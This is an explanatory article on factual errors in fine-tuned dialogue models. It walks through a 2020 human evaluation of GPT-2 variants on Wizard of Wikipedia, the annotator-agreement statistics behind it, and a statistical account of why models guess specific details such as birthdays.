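# Factual Errors in Fine-Tuned Dialogue Models: Wrong Numbers, Dates and Places, and How Annotators Find Them

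## How dialogue models are trained and what counts as a factual error

A dialogue model is a language model trained to write the next turn of a conversation. Dialogue models include today's AI assistants and the much smaller research chatbots of 2020. A fluent, relevant reply can still contain a factual error, which is a statement that is false about the world, regardless of the source the model was given. Often the error is in a specific detail, such as a number, date, place or name, while the rest of the statement is right. Zhao, Wu and Xu (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?*, found that their models were good at commonsense knowledge but often got such details wrong.

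### Next-token prediction and pre-training

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many early dialogue studies used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To produce a reply, the software selects one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

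Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. As Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, a loss function measures how good the predictions were, and the training algorithm then changes the weights to make the actual text more probable. Developers repeat this over a huge body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness what pre-training produces. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training gives the model knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge.

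The usual measure of success at this task is perplexity. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and one looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". One does the same for every token to be predicted, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. The average is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is the exponential of that average:

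perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gave the three tokens it had to predict probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average negative logarithm is about 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty.

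Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their GPT-2 figures directly with those of older systems with a 60,000-word vocabulary.

A bigger limitation for studying factual errors is that perplexity does not measure truth. Dialogue researchers usually compute it on the reply that a human gave in the same conversation, and a date may be one token in twenty. Take a 20-token reply in which the model gives every token a probability of 0.5. The perplexity is 2. If the model instead gives the correct year a probability of only 0.01, and so will almost always write some other year, the perplexity rises to only about 2.4. A model can therefore predict human conversation well on average and still almost always get wrong the one token that makes the statement true or false.

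### Fine-tuning on conversations

A model that has only been pre-trained continues a text rather than answering a person. When Zhao and colleagues gave conversations to a 24-layer version of GPT-2 without further training, its "replies" averaged 402 tokens. The simple fixes they tried, such as capping the length, generally made the replies ungrammatical.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller set of examples, which for a dialogue model are mostly conversations. Each example pairs the preceding turns with the reply a person wrote, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable, as in pre-training. Researchers can also add a reference text to the input. Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on conversations together with a relevant sentence from Wikipedia, whereas Zhao and colleagues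 removed such texts, so the model had to rely on its weights alone.

Developers of current assistants fine-tune models on examples and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Raschka calls all training after pre-training "post-training", which includes both methods.

### The Wizard of Wikipedia conversations

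Most of the early studies drew their conversations from one dataset, *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built it by paying crowd workers to chat in pairs about topics such as Gouda cheese, commuting and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker, the "apprentice", played a curious learner. The other, the "wizard", played someone knowledgeable and could read passages from Wikipedia that the apprentice did not see. The researchers planned to replace the human wizard with a model afterwards, as in "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person stands in for a machine.

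Before each of the wizard's turns, a search system fetched the first paragraphs of the seven articles that best matched the last two turns of the conversation. It added the first ten sentences of the article on the chosen topic, which gave the wizard about 61 sentences to choose from. The wizard clicked on the most relevant sentence, or on "no sentence used", which happened in 6.2% of turns, and then wrote a reply. Wizards were instructed to use the sentence in an engaging way and not simply parrot it. The dataset records the sentence they clicked on, so later researchers could compare each reply with the sentence it was supposed to be based on.

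The resulting dataset has 22,311 conversations with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics. Dinan and colleagues split the test conversations into two halves of nearly equal size. The "seen" half has new conversations about 533 topics that also occur in the training data, while the "unseen" half covers 58 topics that do not. Unseen topics are much harder. A model that Dinan and colleagues trained without access to any Wikipedia text had a perplexity of 41.8 on the seen half and 87.0 on the unseen half. However, these topics are unseen only in the fine-tuning conversations, and the pre-training data of a model like GPT-2 may well include them.

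Dinan and colleagues had people talk with their models and rate from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. They also measured how many words the models' replies shared with the Wikipedia article on the topic. In a chat about showers, one model produced the claim that the ancient Greeks were the first people to have them, but neither measure required anyone to check whether this was true.

### Truth, support and checkability

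Checking a reply means asking whether it makes a verifiable claim (one that evidence could confirm or refute), whether that claim is true, and whether the source given to the model supports it. These are separate questions, but studies often mix them.

Take an invented case. The model receives a passage that describes the Eiffel Tower as an iron tower in Paris and gives no date. It replies: "I love the Eiffel Tower. It opened in 1889." Is what it states about the tower true? Yes, the tower did open in 1889. Does the passage support the date? No. Does the reply make a verifiable claim? Partly, since only the second sentence is one. Small changes to the date or the passage move the answers independently of each other:

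| Sentence in the reply | Date in the passage | Verifiable? | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love the Eiffel Tower." | none | no | does not apply | does not apply |
| "It opened in 1889." | none | yes | yes | no |
| "It opened in 1899." | none | yes | no | no |
| "It opened in 1899." | 1899, a misprint | yes | no | yes |

In the last row, the model repeats its source, as its developers wanted, but the user still gets a wrong year. The second row confuses people more often, because a true statement there counts against the model. Santhanam and colleagues call a reply "consistent" if it accurately portrays the supplied text and "correct" if it is accurate about the world. In one of their examples, a reply adds that the tennis player Novak Djokovic has been among the world's top ten. They label it as hallucinated because the supplied sentence does not contain that information,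 but note that such a reply may still be correct.

*BEGIN*, a collection of about 12,000 machine-written replies with human labels, follows a similar rule. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) classes a *BEGIN* reply as "not attributable" if it contains any information the source doesn't support, whether or not that information is true. The whole Eiffel Tower reply fails this standard because of one date that is correct but not in the source. Dziri and colleagues first tried to separate replies that contradict the source from replies that only go beyond it, but gave up because the boundary was too hard to define and annotate. They kept a separate class for "generic" replies such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic", reasoning that a model should lose less credit for admitting ignorance than for misleading someone.

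Some papers use "hallucination" for factual errors, some for unsupported statements, and some for both, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which the annotators counted. An unsupported statement is one that a given source does not back, but it may still be true, so a high rate of unsupported statements does not by itself show a high rate of factual errors.

Annotators also have to answer these questions in different ways. They can tell whether a reply makes a verifiable claim by reading it, and whether the passage supports the reply by comparing the two. They need outside evidence to judge whether the claim is true, which in practice usually means using a search engine. Zhao and colleagues call this last judgment "knowledge correctness".

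### How far annotators agree

These verdicts depend on human judgement, so researchers commonly give the same reply to several annotators and report how well their labels match. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, points out that the percentage of matching labels can overestimate reliability, especially when one label is far more common than the others. For example, two annotators who each marked 90% of the replies as true at random, without reading them, would still agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

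Measures of inter-annotator agreement correct for this. Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the average score over all replies, where a reply's score is the share of annotator pairs that gave it the same label. If three out of four annotators mark a reply as true and the fourth marks it as false, three of the six pairs match, and the reply scores 0.5. The chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. If 70% of all labels are "true" and 30% are "false", the chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

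With an observed agreement of 0.85 and a chance agreement of 0.58, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.27 / 0.42, or about 0.64. The annotators' agreement is therefore about 64% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means that they always agree, 0 means that they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that.

It is less clear whether a kappa of 0.64 is good enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb for two annotators: values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, advise caution with such cut-offs because kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. In the example above, if 90% of the labels were "true" instead of 70%, chance agreement would be 0.82, and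 the same observed agreement of 0.85 would yield a kappa of only about 0.17. Two studies can therefore report very different kappas just because one tested a model that makes fewer errors.

A high kappa does not mean that the annotators are right. If all four annotators accept a plausible but wrong year without looking it up, they agree perfectly. Kappa measures whether a verdict is repeatable, but the verdict's accuracy depends on how the annotators checked the claim.

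Some studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Fleiss' kappa, alpha can handle missing labels and graded scales such as 1 to 5. When every annotator has labelled every item and the labels are plain categories, the choice hardly matters. In the scenarios Zapf and colleagues simulated, the two measures' true values differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

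## The 2020 study: GPT-2 conversing without reference texts

The person playing the expert in *Wizard of Wikipedia* could look facts up. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model also needs to look up facts to hold such a conversation. Earlier studies had found that pre-trained models could answer factual questions from their weights alone. If models could also do this in conversation, developers could drop the search system and the document collection. The model would then be simpler and might cope better with new topics.

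The researchers removed the reference texts from *Wizard of Wikipedia* and two similar datasets, CMU Document Grounded Conversations and Topical-Chat. The CMU conversations are about films, and Topical-Chat's speakers could also read newspaper articles and "fun facts" from Reddit. The models received at most the last 128 tokens of a conversation and had to write the informed speaker's next turn.

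The models no longer had the passages, but some facts from them remained in the input because speakers had copied them into earlier turns. In a conversation about Ireland, for example, one speaker had already given the population as about 6.6 million in 2011.

### Three versions of GPT-2 and a model that reads

The study compares three versions of GPT-2, each with 345 million parameters (another word for weights):

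- DialoGPT, which Microsoft researchers made by training GPT-2 further on 147 million Reddit conversations.
- Fine-tuned DialoGPT, which Zhao and colleagues trained again on the conversations in their datasets.
- Fine-tuned GPT-2, which had the same final training but skipped the Reddit conversations.

DialoGPT is already a fine-tuned model in the broad sense, so "before fine-tuning" means before training on the knowledge-rich conversations. The training set of *Wizard of Wikipedia* had 18,430 of these, far fewer than the Reddit data. The comparison excluded ordinary GPT-2 because it wrote long texts instead of replies.

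The main comparison was with DRD (Disentangled Response Decoder), which does read passages. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Low-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*. Wei Wu worked on both papers, but their first authors are different people named Zhao.

DRD writes a reply one word at a time, and for each word it picks one of three components. One continues the sentence grammatically, one draws on the conversation, and one draws on the roughly 61 Wikipedia sentences that the dataset supplies for each turn. The third component produced 56% of the words in replies to the *Wizard of Wikipedia* test conversations. It can either choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the sentences:

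P(word) = g × P_vocab(word) + (1 − g) × A(word)

P_vocab is the probability the component gives the word as an ordinary vocabulary choice. A(word) is the total attention weight the network places on the word wherever it occurs in the supplied sentences. The network also computes g, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between P_vocab and A(word).

Suppose the right word is "1985", the year the band Guns N' Roses formed. With invented values of g = 0.3, P_vocab = 0.001 and A = 0.6, the probability of "1985" is 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.42, and nearly all of that comes from copying. A model without passages can get the year only from its weights and the conversation. In an actual example, DRD replied that Guns N' Roses came from Los Angeles and had released six studio albums. Both details were in the supplied sentences.

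DRD is a poor control for measuring what the passages contribute, however. It is a recurrent network, an older design than GPT-2's, and its developers pre-trained it on different data, about 15 million Reddit exchanges and the opening paragraphs of some 5 million Wikipedia articles. A difference between DRD and GPT-2 could come from the passages, the design or the training. GPT-2 with the same passages would have been a better control, but the study did not include it.

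### Why automatic scores were not enough

Zhao and colleagues first scored the replies automatically. One of their measures, unigram F1, compares the words in a model's reply with those in the human reply at the same point. It combines the share of the model's words that occur in the human reply with the share of the human's words that occur in the model's. If the human wrote "He died in 1977" and the model wrote "He died in 1969", both shares are three out of four and the score is 75%. A completely different but true reply could score close to zero.

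On the seen topics, fine-tuned DialoGPT scored 19.0%, DRD 19.3% and fine-tuned GPT-2 14.4%. Before fine-tuning, DialoGPT scored 8.4%. Zhao and colleagues noted that a conversation can continue well in many ways, so they did not want to base their conclusion on such scores. Because human labour is expensive, they limited the human evaluation to *Wizard of Wikipedia* and to four models (DRD and the three versions of GPT-2).

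They drew 500 conversation contexts at random from the test set of seen topics and another 500 from the unseen topics. The four models each wrote a reply to every context, which makes 4,000 replies. The researchers mixed the replies together and shuffled them before showing them to four well-educated native speakers. Each annotator gave each reply five yes-or-no labels:

- Fluency: is it good English?
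- Coherence: does it fit the conversation?
- Knowledge existence: does it carry any knowledge?
- Knowledge relevance: does that knowledge have to do with the conversation?
- Knowledge correctness: is that knowledge true?

The last label made the study unusual. In *Low-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, which introduced the DRD model, three annotators saw the reference text and rated how relevant the knowledge in a reply was from 0 to 2, but they did not judge whether that knowledge was true.

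Zhao and colleagues encouraged their annotators to use search engines for difficult decisions. If an annotator saw no knowledge in a reply, it automatically scored zero for both relevance and correctness. A friendly remark such as "It is!" therefore lowers a model's correctness score as much as a wrong date does.

The results, in percent of all replies, were:

| Topics | Model | Fluent | Coherent | Carries knowledge | Relevant | Correct | Kappa |
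|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | DialoGPT | 94.0 | 62.0 | 33.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 | 0.64 |
| Seen | DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 95.4 | 77.8 | 74.6 | 61.8 | 42.6 | 0.68 |
| Seen | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 67.0 | 47.6 | 0.61 |
| Seen | DRD | 84.2 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 50.4 | 0.62 |
| Unseen | DialoGPT | 94.4 | 67.6 | 25.6 | 20.8 | 13.8 | 0.64 |
| Unseen | DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 96.4 | 78.4 | 68.8 | 56.6 | 36.0 | 0.63 |
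| Unseen | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 97.0 | 82.2 | 74.6 | 64.2 | 41.4 | 0.61 |
| Unseen | DRD | 83.8 | 74.8 | 64.2 | 55.4 | 42.0 | 0.68 |

The annotators found fine-tuned GPT-2 more coherent and more often correct than fine-tuned DialoGPT, even though GPT-2 had a lower F1 score because its replies shared fewer words with the human ones.

Every kappa is above 0.6, which Zhao and colleagues read as substantial agreement. But they report only one kappa for each model and test set, covering all five labels. Fluency is much easier to judge than truth, so the combined figure may hide disagreement about truth. The automatic zeros also raise agreement, because two annotators who both see no knowledge in a reply agree on three labels without checking any facts.

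Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they combined the labels into one kappa. If they pooled them, annotators who labelled at random, but said "yes" to each label as often as the table shows for fine-tuned GPT-2 on seen topics, would reach a kappa of about 0.14 instead of 0, because nearly everyone says "yes" to fluency. Agreement on correctness alone could be well below 0.6, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether it is.

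### The choice of denominator

The correctness column has all replies as its denominator, including those that state no facts. It mixes two things, how often a model says something factual and how often it is right when it does:

correct share of all replies = share that carry knowledge × correct share of those that carry knowledge

The second factor is the correctness column divided by the knowledge column. For fine-tuned GPT-2 on seen topics, that is 47.6 / 77.4, or 61%.

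The next table gives the results as numbers of replies out of 500. All 40 published percentages are multiples of 0.2, which is one reply in 500, so Zhao and colleagues seem to have merged the four annotators' labels into one verdict per reply. They do not say what rule they used or how they handled two-two splits.

| Topics | Model | Replies with knowledge | Judged correct | Not judged correct | Correct share |
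|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | DialoGPT | 166 | 105 | 61 | 63% |
| Seen | DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 373 | 213 | 160 | 57% |
| Seen | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 387 | 238 | 149 | 61% |
| Seen | DRD | 339 | 252 | 87 | 74% |
| Unseen | DialoGPT | 128 | 69 | 59 | 54% |
| Unseen | DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 344 | 180 | 164 | 52% |
| Unseen | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 373 | 207 | 166 | 55% |
| Unseen | DRD | 321 | 210 | 111 | 65% |

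Fine-tuning made DialoGPT assert facts far more often, but there is no sign that it made the model more accurate. On seen topics, the published correctness figure doubled from 21.0% to 42.6% because the number of replies containing facts rose from 166 to 373. The number of wrong replies also rose, from 61 to 160. The share of factual replies that were correct fell from 63% to 57% on seen topics and from 54% to 52% on unseen topics. With only 166 and 128 factual replies before fine-tuning, these small drops could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that fine-tuning made the model less accurate either.

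In one conversation from the study, two people are talking about Baton Rouge, the capital of Louisiana, and one asks whether it is a nice place to live or visit. Before fine-tuning, DialoGPT answered that it was a nice town. After fine-tuning, it answered that it was the 32nd largest metropolitan area, which is wrong. An annotator who treats the first reply as opinion has to give it a zero for correctness, the same as the second, although only the second could mislead anyone.

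The comparison between GPT-2 and DRD also depends on the denominator. Out of all replies, DRD gave 252 correct ones on seen topics and fine-tuned GPT-2 gave 238. On unseen topics, the counts were 210 and 207. These differences mean little in samples of 500. But DRD stated facts less often, so a larger share of its replies that carried knowledge were correct, at 74% to GPT-2's 61% on seen topics and 65% to 55% on unseen topics. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

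The difference between GPT-2 and DRD lies almost entirely in whether the facts were true, since about 86% of the replies with knowledge were relevant to the conversation in both models. On seen topics, 67.0% of GPT-2's replies carried relevant knowledge but only 47.6% carried correct knowledge, so at least 19.4% of all its replies were on topic but wrong. For DRD, the figure is at least 7.2%. Users are probably least likely to notice these errors, because nothing else about the reply looks odd.

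The better denominator depends on the question. Someone deciding how far to trust the model's factual statements needs the share of factual replies that are correct. A developer who wants a chatbot to be informative also needs the share of all replies that give correct information, because a model could get a perfect score on the first measure by stating only a few safe facts. Google later reported both shares, under separate names, for its LaMDA model. Users might care most about how often they are told something false. On seen topics, this happened in about 12% of all replies from DialoGPT, 32% after it was fine-tuned, 30% for fine-tuned GPT-2 and 17% for DRD.

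These shares don't compare the models on the same facts, because each model generated its own claims. A model that sticks to common knowledge will look more accurate than one that gives dates and rankings, even if it has learned fewer facts. DialoGPT may have benefited from this before fine-tuning. For example, when asked whether an iguana's bite hurts, it answered only that the bite does hurt.

The lower accuracy on unseen topics may not be due to their absence from the fine-tuning data. DialoGPT was also less accurate on them before fine-tuning (54% against 63%), when it had not been trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia* at all and both sets of topics were equally new to it in that respect. The gap could be chance in samples this small, or the 58 unseen topics may be harder to get right.

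### Checking the wrong replies

Zhao and colleagues printed eight different replies as examples of mistakes, most of them with a short note on what is wrong.

In one conversation, a speaker from Nashville mentions visiting Graceland, Elvis Presley's home. Fine-tuned GPT-2 replies, "He moved to Nashville, Tennessee when he was 14 in 1926." The note beside this reply is "wrong time".

An annotator can see a problem before searching, because someone who was 14 in 1926 was born in about 1912 and would have been in his forties when Presley became famous. The annotator can then find a biography such as *Elvis Presley* (Wilson, 2007), written for the Mississippi Historical Society. Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, on January 8, 1935, nine years after the supposed move. His family did move to Tennessee in the autumn of 1948, when he was 13, but they went to Memphis. The reply gets only the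 state right. The year is off by 22, the age is off by one and the city is wrong.

The note doesn't mention the wrong city, possibly because the wrong year was already enough to score the reply zero and there was no need to check the rest. The wrong city is also more plausible than the wrong year, since Nashville is famous for its music and the other speaker had just mentioned it. The model may have taken the city from that mention.

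Suppose the model had instead written that Presley moved to Nashville at 13 in 1948. The year and age are now right and the sentence sounds sensible, so only someone who looks it up will notice that the city is wrong. The annotators were supposed to search when they found it difficult to decide, but a plausible error doesn't seem difficult to judge. They probably marked some wrong replies as correct for this reason, in which case the true accuracy of all four models is somewhat lower than the table shows.

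Given the same conversation, fine-tuned DialoGPT generated a reply that put Presley's death in 1969. The date is easy to check, and the correct one is August 16, 1977.

When a speaker was surprised to learn that Kurt Cobain was in the band Nirvana, fine-tuned DialoGPT confirmed that he was and added that he was "born and raised in Los Angeles, California". Cobain was born in Aberdeen, Washington, and grew up in that area. The note, "wrong location", is accurate and complete. But the reply also correctly states that Cobain was in Nirvana, and the annotators had only one correctness label for the whole reply, so a reply with any error gets a zero, no matter how many errors it contains.

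This puts models that state more facts per reply at a disadvantage. If a model gets each fact right 80% of the time, independently of the others, 80% of its one-fact replies will be entirely correct, but only 64% of its two-fact replies and 51% of its three-fact replies. Zhao and colleagues did not count the facts in each reply, so some of the differences between the models could come from how many facts their replies contain.

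The Baton Rouge reply takes more interpretation because it doesn't say what region the ranking of 32nd covers. The obvious reading is the United States, where the Baton Rouge metropolitan area is about 66th by population. An annotator has to check the ranking for the metropolitan area, not the city, which was 108th in the 2020 census. Rankings also change as populations grow, so the annotator should use figures from the time of the reply. The date makes no difference here, because no recent figure would put the area near 32nd, but it would make a reply that said "65th" much harder to judge.

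The last example concerns Luca Pacioli, an Italian mathematician. A speaker who works as an accountant mentions him and the year 1494, and the other speaker asks what he did for accountancy. Fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote that he "developed the concept of accounting in 1795". The year is impossible because Pacioli died in 1517. GPT-2's input already contained a better year, 1494, when Pacioli published a textbook with one of the first printed descriptions of double-entry bookkeeping.

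The sentence's main claim would be false even with the correct year, because accounting goes back to ancient Mesopotamia and Italian merchants were using double-entry bookkeeping about two centuries before Pacioli described it. The reply then includes a confused sentence in which the speaker is both a customer of banks and a provider of services. Zhao and colleagues chose the reply to illustrate a different weakness, that the fine-tuned models sometimes join pieces of knowledge awkwardly.

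The examples are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the models are weak on specific details. Five of the eight bad replies contain a wrong year, ranking or place, whereas only one of the six replies printed as good examples from the fine-tuned models contains a year. Roughly 40% to 50% of the fine-tuned models' factual replies were not correct. But Zhao and colleagues picked the examples by hand and published no count of errors by type, so we can't tell how many of those replies failed because of a specific detail.

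Annotators may also have been more lenient with vague statements. One of the "good" replies calls the University of Chicago one of the oldest universities in the United States. It was founded in 1890, more than 250 years after Harvard, and many American universities are older. An annotator could easily have refuted a wrong founding year, but "one of the oldest" contains no definite fact to look up. If annotators were more lenient with such claims, the apparent weakness on numbers and dates could be partly because those errors are easier to catch.

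### The positive conclusion and a later test

Zhao and colleagues concluded that a pre-trained model fine-tuned on a few conversations that contain knowledge can reply properly and informatively without an external source.

Fine-tuned GPT-2 received no passages, yet it gave almost as many correct replies as DRD, a model that received about 61 Wikipedia sentences at every turn. That is a lot of usable knowledge for a model of its size to have picked up from predicting text. GPT-2 was also more coherent than DRD and clearly more fluent, 96.8% against 84.2% on seen topics. However, the researchers reported that DRD handles details better because of its external knowledge, and they named combining pre-trained models with such knowledge as an important direction for future work.

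However, they also wrote that the fine-tuned models outperform the best existing model in human judgment. This is true of fluency, coherence and the amount of relevant knowledge, but not of correctness, where DRD is slightly ahead even when correct replies are counted as a share of all replies. The study supports the claim that GPT-2's weights held enough knowledge for an informed-sounding conversation, but the models' factual replies were correct only 55% to 61% of the time, which is too low to rely on.

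In *Eliciting Knowledge from Large Pre-Trained Models for Unsupervised Knowledge-Grounded Conversation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested a larger DialoGPT, with 774 million parameters, on a related task. They fine-tuned it to write the Wikipedia sentence that the human wizard had selected, instead of the wizard's reply. Three annotators then checked 100 of its sentences on seen topics and 100 on unseen ones, routinely using search engines to gather evidence. They labelled each sentence as supported, refuted or lacking enough information to decide, and the majority label counted.

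Most of the sentences were supported and only about 10% were refuted. The 2020 result looks far worse, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 10% leaves out every sentence for which the annotators found no evidence either way, whereas the 2020 annotators had to call each reply correct or not. The model was also twice as large and had learned to imitate encyclopedia sentences. Li and colleagues still considered its output too risky to put directly into a dialogue system, and used it only to help another model choose among real Wikipedia sentences.

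The study's agreement figures are also more informative because it reports them separately for different judgments. The annotators agreed perfectly on whether a sentence was related to the conversation, with a kappa of 1, but reached only 0.698 on whether it was verifiable and what the evidence showed.

The same paper includes the comparison that was missing in 2020. It tested KnowledGPT, other researchers' fine-tuned GPT-2 that also selects from supplied passages. Annotators found false facts in about 1% of its replies on both seen and unseen topics, and on seen topics they rated it the most informative of the models tested. The exact figure is uncertain because each sample had only about 100 replies and the kappa across all the labels in that evaluation was 0.415. But 1% is far below the roughly 30% of all replies in which GPT-2 without passages had stated something that annotators did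 not accept as correct.

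## Why models guess birthdays: a statistical explanation

When GPT-2 wrote that Presley moved to Nashville at 14 in 1926, it got the form of a biography right. Thousands of texts describe people moving to a city at a certain age in a certain year. A model can learn this form from other people's biographies, but not when Presley moved.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains a distinction that the theorists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala draw between "systematic" facts, whose truth follows from underlying rules, and "arbitrary" facts, which a model has to learn from observation. A model that has processed many texts about mammals can infer that an unfamiliar mammal breathes air. A birthday is arbitrary because a model can't infer it from other facts. It may appear in only one obituary, and if the training data lack that obituary, the model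 can only guess.

### Learning the form before the fact

Pre-training hardly penalises a model for learning only the form. Suppose it predicts 19 tokens of a 20-token sentence perfectly and spreads its probability for the remaining one, someone's year of birth, evenly over 100 candidates. Only the year adds to the loss, so the perplexity is

exp(ln 100 / 20) = 1.26

This is close to the perfect score of 1, even though the model gets the year right only 1% of the time. If one sentence in 50 contained such a year and the model predicted every other token perfectly, the perplexity over all 1,000 tokens would be 1.005.

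The best strategy for a model that has no information about a person's birth year is to spread its probability over many years. In biographies, "was born in" is nearly always followed by a year and hardly ever by an admission of ignorance, so a model that gave most of its probability to such an admission would have a much higher loss. When the software then selects a token, it produces a specific year that looks the same as one the model has learned.

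In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked this process in small models they trained on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a home city. The models first learned which values were common, such as which cities turned up as birthplaces. Their performance then stalled at the level an ideal model would reach with no knowledge of individuals. They began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, possibly because a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the details belong to that person.

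When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the models were slowest to learn about the rarest people. As soon as the models learned details about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. Fine-tuning on these new people quickly damaged the facts the models had already stored.

### From writing statements to classifying them

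In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. The researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, which is a factual error rather than an unsupported statement.

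They explain such errors by linking writing to an easier task, which is to tell valid statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones, and assume that the training data contain only valid texts. A classification test draws half of its items from the same distribution as the training data and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test. One accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

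error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a text from E. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce texts that the classifier accepts.

When a person's birthday does not appear in the training data and "I don't know" is not an allowed answer, one date is valid and 364 are false, so the classifier's threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. Since the classifier accepts nothing, δ is 0. The lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

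The general proof looks separately at the two mistakes a classifier can make:

- It can accept a false text. The model then generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, while the text's share of the test is only 1/(2|E|). The model therefore produces such texts at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
- It can reject a valid text. Valid texts make up half of the test, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. The model must generate texts from below the threshold about as often, apart from the gap δ. But each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all of them together account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest must be errors.

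The argument holds only if δ is small, which is a weak form of calibration. A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because if the model gave too much total probability to the accepted texts, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the loss. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pre-training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

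### The singleton rate

For birthdays and similar details, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends on how often facts appear in the training data. They assume each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of all other questions. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know".

The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose that six of ten examples give Einstein's birthday, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a person who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, although half of the four people are singletons.

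The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often the next question will be about a fact missing from the training data. This kind of estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be a new species is about 20%. The errors that the theorem guarantees come from the missing facts, so the bound holds even if a model memorises every fact that appears once in its training data.

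With a probability of at least 99%, any training method satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The numerator 2 stands for the two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance in which examples end up in the training data.

For birthdays, |E| is 364 and 2/|E| is about 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 20% and an assumed δ of 0.01, the bound depends on N as follows:

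| Training examples N | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 6.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 17.9% |

The 20% figure is nearly the best possible for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues describe a method that memorises every answer in the training data. For all other questions, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise guesses at random. With a billion examples and the same singleton rate, its error rate would be at most about 20.0%.

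Real training data violate several of the assumptions. They contain falsehoods, people state the same fact in different ways, and users don't ask about facts in proportion to how often those facts appear online. Kalai and colleagues expect these departures to raise the error rate. But real facts are also less random than the theorem assumes. A model can narrow down a person's year of birth from their career, but not the day and month.

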